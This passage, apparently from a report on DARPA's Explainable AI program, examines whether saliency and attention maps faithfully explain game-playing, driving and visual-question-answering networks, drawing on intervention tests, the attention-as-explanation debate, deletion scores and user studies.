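In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. These correlations are real, and a viewer could well have noticed them, although Atrey and colleagues described them as no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation remained significant for only one, at −0.126. Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play may have produced the other four correlations. However, the samples for those four enemies were smaller, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

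Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but can't establish an explanation without other evidence. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, used the maps to explore the behaviour of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The maps didn't highlight the ghosts, so the researchers checked the game's rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

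### Is the map wrong, or the reading?

The experiments covered two games and one training algorithm. Atrey and colleagues called their choice of model arbitrary and presented the method as their main contribution. They picked their hypotheses by watching for unusual, interesting or popular behavior rather than by sampling from the 46 published claims. Their results therefore show that a natural reading of a map can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

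A bigger issue is that a failed prediction can refute an interpretation of a map without showing that the map is wrong. Suppose a Breakout agent responds only to the bricks in the third column from the left. When there is a tunnel in that column, a faithful map is bright around the tunnel. If an experimenter moves the tunnel to the eighth column, a faithful map should be dark there, because the agent doesn't respond to that column. Both maps are right, and the mistake was concluding from the first one that the agent recognizes tunnels.

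Other Toybox experiments suggest that the behavior of Breakout agents does depend on a tunnel's position. Foley and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would finish the tunnel, and timed how long an agent took to hit it. They repeated this for every brick, with 30 trials each. An agent that exploits tunnels should finish any of them quickly. Instead, an agent trained for 10 million steps favored the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million steps favored the center column, wherever the tunnel was. These agents learned with a different algorithm from the one Atrey and colleagues used, so the results don't establish why the tunnel maps changed, but they make it plausible that the cause was a change in the agent's response.

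Amidar provides similar evidence. The enemies follow fixed routes in the original game. Tosch and colleagues let them move in other ways, started them close to the player and disabled the jump button, which lets the player escape. The agent then died quickly, although disabling the button made little difference when the enemies started in their usual places. The researchers suggested that agents had memorized the enemies' routes rather than learned to avoid enemies. Such an agent might respond little to an enemy's distance, in which case a faithful map wouldn't show much of a response. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found Amidar agents brittle under small changes to the game.

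An experimenter must record both the agent's behaviour and the saliency map to tell whether the map is faithful. Atrey and colleagues did this for the Amidar score, where they measured reward, but they measured only the maps for the tunnel and the enemies.

These experiments can't show whether a map depends on the model's weights, because the weights never changed. A map that merely outlined the objects on the screen would follow the tunnel wherever it went, so it would appear to confirm that the agent recognizes tunnels even if the agent's weights were random. Conversely, a map could depend on every weight and still mislead someone who reads a strategy into it. Oregon State's blur maps may have both problems, since Huber and colleagues found that the maps depended only weakly on the output layer.

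*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers who explain game-playing agents have continued to use heatmaps mainly as an exploratory tool. Some researchers now make testing the explanation part of the method. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model explains an agent's decisions using several tools, including scores for the importance of each input. But it can verify an explanation only with tools that test the agent's decisions directly, for example by editing the state of the game.

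### Who paid for the study

Atrey, Clary and Jensen all worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. At the start of the project, Charles River Analytics announced that the university was part of the DARPA XAI team it led. The team planned to explain networks by building causal models of them, so experiments of this kind would have fitted its work.

The contract numbers don't match, however. Atrey and colleagues credit Air Force contract FA8750-17-C-0120, but Charles River's contract was FA8750-17-C-0118, according to AFCEA's award notice, *Charles River Analytics to Provide Artificial Intelligence*. The notice doesn't mention DARPA, but its $8,005,056 amount and May 2021 completion date fit the four-year award of nearly $8 million that the company announced.

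Jensen's group also credited the -0120 contract for other work, including the first Toybox paper and *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019), which is unrelated to heatmaps. *Causal Inference using Gaussian Processes with Structured Latent Confounders* (2020), which Jensen co-wrote, assigns -0120 to a program called CAML in its acknowledgments and a different contract, HR001120C0031, to XAI. It may have swapped the two labels, because -0120 appears from its number to date from 2017, when XAI began, and the other contract from 2020, but this is a guess. The study came from a university in the program, but it is not confirmed that the program funded it.

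### Masking what a network attends to

A region with a high weight in an attention map may still have no effect on the network's output. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), Kim and Canny looked for the regions that did affect their driving network by sampling points from the attention map, grouping them into clusters and outlining each cluster. They then masked one outlined area at a time in the camera image and checked whether the network's steering predictions got worse. If masking an area had no effect, they could remove that area from the explanation.

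Kim and Canny tested the network on three datasets totalling 16 hours of driving. Adding attention didn't make its steering less accurate, and the areas that survived the masking step included features that human drivers use. This resemblance to human drivers makes the maps plausible, but the evidence that they are faithful comes from the masking.

This still changes pixels, however, and an image of a road with a patch cut out is as unnatural as a blurred Atari frame. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results of masking tests depend on the size of the masked areas and on what replaces them. In a driving simulator, an experimenter could instead remove a car from the road and render the scene without it.

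Attention maps can also be too diffuse to interpret. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding a standard attention layer to the driving network ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose" maps that didn't make the network easier to understand.

The best-known dispute about attention concerns text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. They found that the attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out. They could also often find very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output.

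Different attention weights can produce the same output. An attention layer passes on a weighted sum of the word vectors, $c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. In a recurrent network, each word's vector also carries information about its neighbors. Suppose that "great" and "film" have the same vector. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) then give the same sum and the same output, but one heatmap highlights "great" and the other "film". The cells of an image can share information in a similar way, because each cell's features depend on the area around it.

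Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time, after training. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so a trained network might never produce the altered weights. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then found that on some datasets, a network with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets were of little use for testing whether attention explains anything. On others, they trained entire networks to match the original's outputs while using different attention, with some success. But when they transferred the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, the original weights worked better than the alternatives,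 so the original attention had captured something useful about the words. They concluded that Jain and Wallace hadn't ruled out attention as a faithful explanation, not that it always is one.

Neither side tested the image systems that the Berkeley and SRI teams built. Masking remains a common way to check heatmaps for such systems. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compares raw attention with several other kinds of map for a model that answers questions about images. Using 1,000 images from each of three datasets, the researchers removed the pixels that were brightest in each map first and measured how much less likely the model's original response became. Their own method matched or outperformed the others.

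## User studies and program records: what the heatmaps did for people and what the teams changed

Randomization and intervention tests compare a heatmap with the network it came from. DARPA's program mostly tested explanations on people, using the five measures that Gunning and Aha list.

### The program's five measures

| Measure | What evaluators look at | Can it expose an unfaithful map? |
|---|---|---|
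| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets general criteria, such as clarity | No, because a clear map can be wrong |
| Explanation satisfaction | Users' own ratings of its completeness, usefulness and accuracy | No, because users rate how accurate it seems |
| Mental model | How well users understand the system and predict its behavior in new situations | Indirectly, if the map leads to wrong predictions |
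| Task performance | How well users do the job that the system supports | Indirectly, if the map leads to bad decisions |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to trust the system and when not to | Indirectly, if the map makes users trust wrong outputs |

None of the five measures directly tests faithfulness. The psychology team worked out how to take the measurements. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. To check their questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was only marginally significant. The bad explanations contained some errors, but they were also sparse and included irrelevant details,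 so the result doesn't show that ratings fall when an explanation is detailed and relevant but wrong.

Asking users to predict the network's output is a better check. If a map highlights a boat but the network relies on the water, a user who believes the map will wrongly expect the network to recognize a boat on a trailer. The experiment catches this mistake only if it includes a boat out of water, because the user's predictions would be correct on ordinary photographs.

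Good performance doesn't guarantee good understanding either. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend using more than one method to find out what users believe about a system. They suggest, for example, counting how many of an expert's concepts appear in a user's account. If the expert had learned those concepts from an unfaithful map, a user who repeated the expert's mistakes would score well.

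Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions: the system without explanations, with full explanations, with partial explanations, and a standard system that can't produce explanations. The partial condition lets researchers isolate what a heatmap adds. But none of the four includes a placebo, such as a map from a randomized network. Without one, it's hard to tell whether users benefit from information about the network or just from having their attention drawn to part of the picture.

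### Deletion and insertion scores

Some researchers on the program's teams also scored maps against the network itself. RISE, the random-masking method that Kate Saenko of Berkeley's team co-wrote, came with two such scores. For the deletion score, a researcher removes pixels in the order given by the map, most important first, and records the probability $p(f)$ that the network still gives the class after losing a fraction $f$ of the pixels. The score is the area under that curve:

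$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p(f)\,df$$

A low score is better because it means the probability fell quickly. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the researcher removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. If it falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 with one map, the area is about 0.24. If it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 with another, the area is about 0.54, so the first map was better at finding pixels that the network needs. The insertion score reverses the process. The researcher starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

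These scores come closer to measuring faithfulness than user ratings do, but they share the weaknesses of other masking tests. The altered images look unnatural, and the result can depend on what fills the masked areas. RISE may also have an advantage on these tests because it makes its own maps by masking images.

### Attention maps for questions about images

SRI's team built networks that answer questions about pictures. Gunning and Aha reported in 2019 that users in initial studies performed substantially better with the team's combined visual and written explanations. Attention maps shown without the text did much worse in a later study.

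In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) showed online workers an image and a question, and asked them whether the network would answer correctly. The workers earned a bonus for accuracy. One group saw no explanation, and another saw a map of the network's average attention in its last layer. The other two groups saw a different attention map together with an "error map", meant to mark regions where the network is prone to make mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

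| What users saw | Overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.18 | 64.02 | 49.31 |
| Average attention map | 56.87 | 63.16 | 49.56 |
| Selected attention map and error map | 60.00 | 59.53 | 60.42 |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.13 | 65.21 | 55.06 |

The ordinary attention map didn't help users predict whether the network would answer correctly. Ray and colleagues found that users expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the network often attended to the right place and still got the answer wrong. In one example, the map highlighted a dump truck, but the network called it a pickup. The researchers measured relevance as the rank correlation between the map and a record of where people looked when answering the same question. The average correlation was almost the same when the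 network was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31).

This failure doesn't show that the attention maps were unfaithful. The network may well have used the truck region and misread it.

To make the error maps, Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the first would fail, then used Grad-CAM to find the image regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. An error map therefore explains the second network's prediction, not how the first network reached its answer. Shown with the selected attention map, the error map helped users spot failures but made them worse at recognizing successes. Ray and colleagues describe the overall gain as an expected 30% improvement, but average accuracy rose by only about three percentage points.

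The "human-like" maps are especially relevant to faithfulness because Ray and colleagues trained them to imitate where people look, so they did not show the attention weights that the first network used. Users who saw them did about as well overall as users who saw real attention weights. But both groups also saw error maps, so the study can't isolate how much either kind of attention map contributed.

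The researchers also built an automatic score for helpfulness. It compares a map's relevance $REL$ on questions that the network answered correctly with its relevance on questions that it got wrong:

$$HELP = z\text{-test}\big(REL_{\text{correct}},\, REL_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

A high score means users can tell right answers from wrong ones by checking whether the map looks sensible. The ordinary attention map scored 0.4. The researchers also picked the highest-scoring map from the network's 48 separate sets of attention weights, which reached 3.87. They then tried to game the score by drawing a blob in the middle of the image whenever the second network predicted a correct answer and a random pattern whenever it predicted a mistake. These drawings scored 14.51, although they contained no information about which parts of the image the first network had used.

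Ray and colleagues state that they measured helpfulness rather than faithfulness, and acknowledge that the invented map was unfaithful. They didn't show the map to users, but their helpfulness score correlated strongly with users' accuracy. A map like this could probably do well on the program's measure of appropriate trust, because it warns users when the model may be wrong. An unfaithful map can therefore score well on the indirect measures in DARPA's list, although those measures can also expose one.

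Ray and colleagues list several earlier studies in which attention maps had not helped much with this kind of task, including *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* by Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020). Park, Hendricks and colleagues, whose work Gunning and Aha cite for Berkeley's team, had more success combining visual and written explanations. Their *Multimodal Explanations* (2018) asked people to guess whether a network had answered correctly, using a set in which half the answers were right. People did better with explanations than without, and better with the combined system than with systems trained to produce only text. This suggests that the visual part helped, but it doesn't show whether the network had used the highlighted regions.

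### Saliency maps and reward bars at Oregon State

Oregon State's team tested heatmaps for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), the team recruited 124 people with no training in AI and showed them a simple strategy game. The agent made 14 decisions, each time choosing which of four quadrants to attack. Participants predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did and, depending on their group, a saliency map, a set of "reward bars", both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

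The reward bars show the future score that the agent expects from each action, broken down into six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The agent learns a separate value $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type $c$ and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

If the agent expects 80 points for destroying a fort in one quadrant and a loss of 30 for harming allies there, the total is 50. If it expects 60 points and a loss of 5 in another quadrant, the total is 55, so it attacks the second. The bars show the numbers that determine the choice, which makes them faithful in a way that few heatmaps are, but they don't explain why the network predicts those numbers.

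The saliency maps were meant to fill that gap. The team changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or changing the object's health by 30%, and recorded how much each reward value shifted. The agent received the game as separate layers for properties such as health and size, so these changes were more meaningful than blurring a patch of pixels. But the team told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The maps measure sensitivity to a change, and a person can look at something without responding to it, so this description made it easy to read too much into them.

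Participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and found a significant difference ($p = 0.012$). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.086$), so the maps may have helped, but the evidence for the bars is stronger.

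The bars also revealed that the agent predicted large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies. This flaw was left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked allies at random. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the bars. The closest equivalent for the saliency maps involved the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death. Ten of them had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants, so a 10-to-5 split could easily arise by chance.

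Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next and didn't improve over time. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly. At some others, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three decisions, the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. Some people in the group with both explanations complained of too much information, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A faithful explanation can fail on these measures because people don't have time to use it.

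### Why two teams chose other explanations

Oregon State's team moved away from saliency maps after this study. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that no single kind of explanation had suited every participant and decision. They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own. They therefore built a new StarCraft II agent that predicts future states and searches through possible moves, and they let users inspect its search tree.

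In one study, the 11 people who could see the search tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations. The other 11, who saw only the values of immediate actions, made 20. The tree contained more to comment on, so the number of comments alone doesn't show better understanding. The team then added a review procedure adapted from the US Army, in which users predict the agent's action before they see it and afterwards write down what happened and why. In a further experiment, users who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for users who had the same explanations without it. The users who followed the procedure also found a significantly larger share of the agent's 10 known flaws, and significantly more of their reports were correct.

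The team knew about the randomization tests, which Anderson and colleagues cited in 2019 in a list of studies comparing saliency methods. They wrote that there was no consensus on the best method, and that they altered whole objects instead of pixels to make the maps easier for people to interpret. Dodge and colleagues attribute the later change to the results of the user study, not to doubts about faithfulness.

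The work at Charles River Analytics is more directly linked to the criticism. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) wanted to answer questions such as whether a vision system would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothing. Such questions are about concepts like clothing, while the system receives pixels. They cite the saliency study by Atrey, Clary and Jensen as evidence that changing inputs at one of these levels and drawing conclusions at the other can mislead. They instead learned a separate causal model that predicts an agent's actions from concepts people use, such as the position and health of an enemy.

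This citation doesn't show that the criticism caused the choice. Jensen co-wrote both papers, and before the saliency study appeared in December 2019, Gunning and Aha had described the team's plan to include and remove concepts in experiments. Charles River's team also had no heatmap method in the early program accounts, so it wasn't abandoning one.

The team had a more basic problem with its first agent, which played Amidar well and appeared to dodge enemies. The explanations of the agent's choices made no sense, and the researchers at first suspected a fault in their explanation software. They then removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited, and the agent's score fell sharply each time. Witty and colleagues had found the same weakness. In their tests, filling in a single line segment at the start of a game cut an agent's reward by a factor of about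 ten. Druce and colleagues concluded that their own agent had memorized good actions for familiar situations and that its choices were "fundamentally unexplainable".

For its final study, the team used a small StarCraft II game in which participants could play alone or hand some of their units to an AI helper. The researchers built specific failures into the helper. For example, it might stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. It performed badly in about a third of the rounds, so participants had reason to learn when to use it. They played without the helper, then with it, and again after studying explanations from the causal model.

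The explanations improved participants' understanding and scores, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them. Some participants moved their own units to avoid triggering a failure. The researchers knew exactly what caused the failures, and an explanation that gave the wrong causes would have been little help. These results are therefore better evidence of faithfulness than a satisfaction rating would be. But participants always received the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The study also didn't compare the causal explanations with heatmaps.

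Some participants rejected correct explanations because a human would never fail in the way described. This is the opposite problem from a map that is persuasive but unfaithful. Such explanations would score poorly on a satisfaction questionnaire because they accurately describe a strange system.

### What remained in the program's records and software

Neither team says it changed its method because DARPA told it to. Gunning and Aha's 2019 article doesn't cite the randomization tests, which had appeared less than a year earlier, and it describes work leading up to the fall of 2018. None of these accounts mentions DARPA changing its policy because of the criticism.

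Heatmaps also remained in the program's public toolkit, XAITK. Kitware, a software company on Berkeley's team, led the toolkit's creation and promoted it in September 2022, well after the main critiques, in a post called *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (Kitware, 2022). The tools in XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* include similarity-based saliency maps, saliency maps for multi-step reasoning, and an SRI system that uses attention to help explain its analysis of brain tumor scans. Some of these tools also offer other forms of explanation, such as the SRI system's counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed its output.

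Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that DARPA brought after-the-fact explanations into the mainstream by funding techniques like Grad-CAM, while models that are understandable by design became an afterthought. The program probably did make these methods more prominent. But Grad-CAM predates the program, and DARPA also funded teams at UCLA and UT Dallas, among others, to work on interpretable models from the start.
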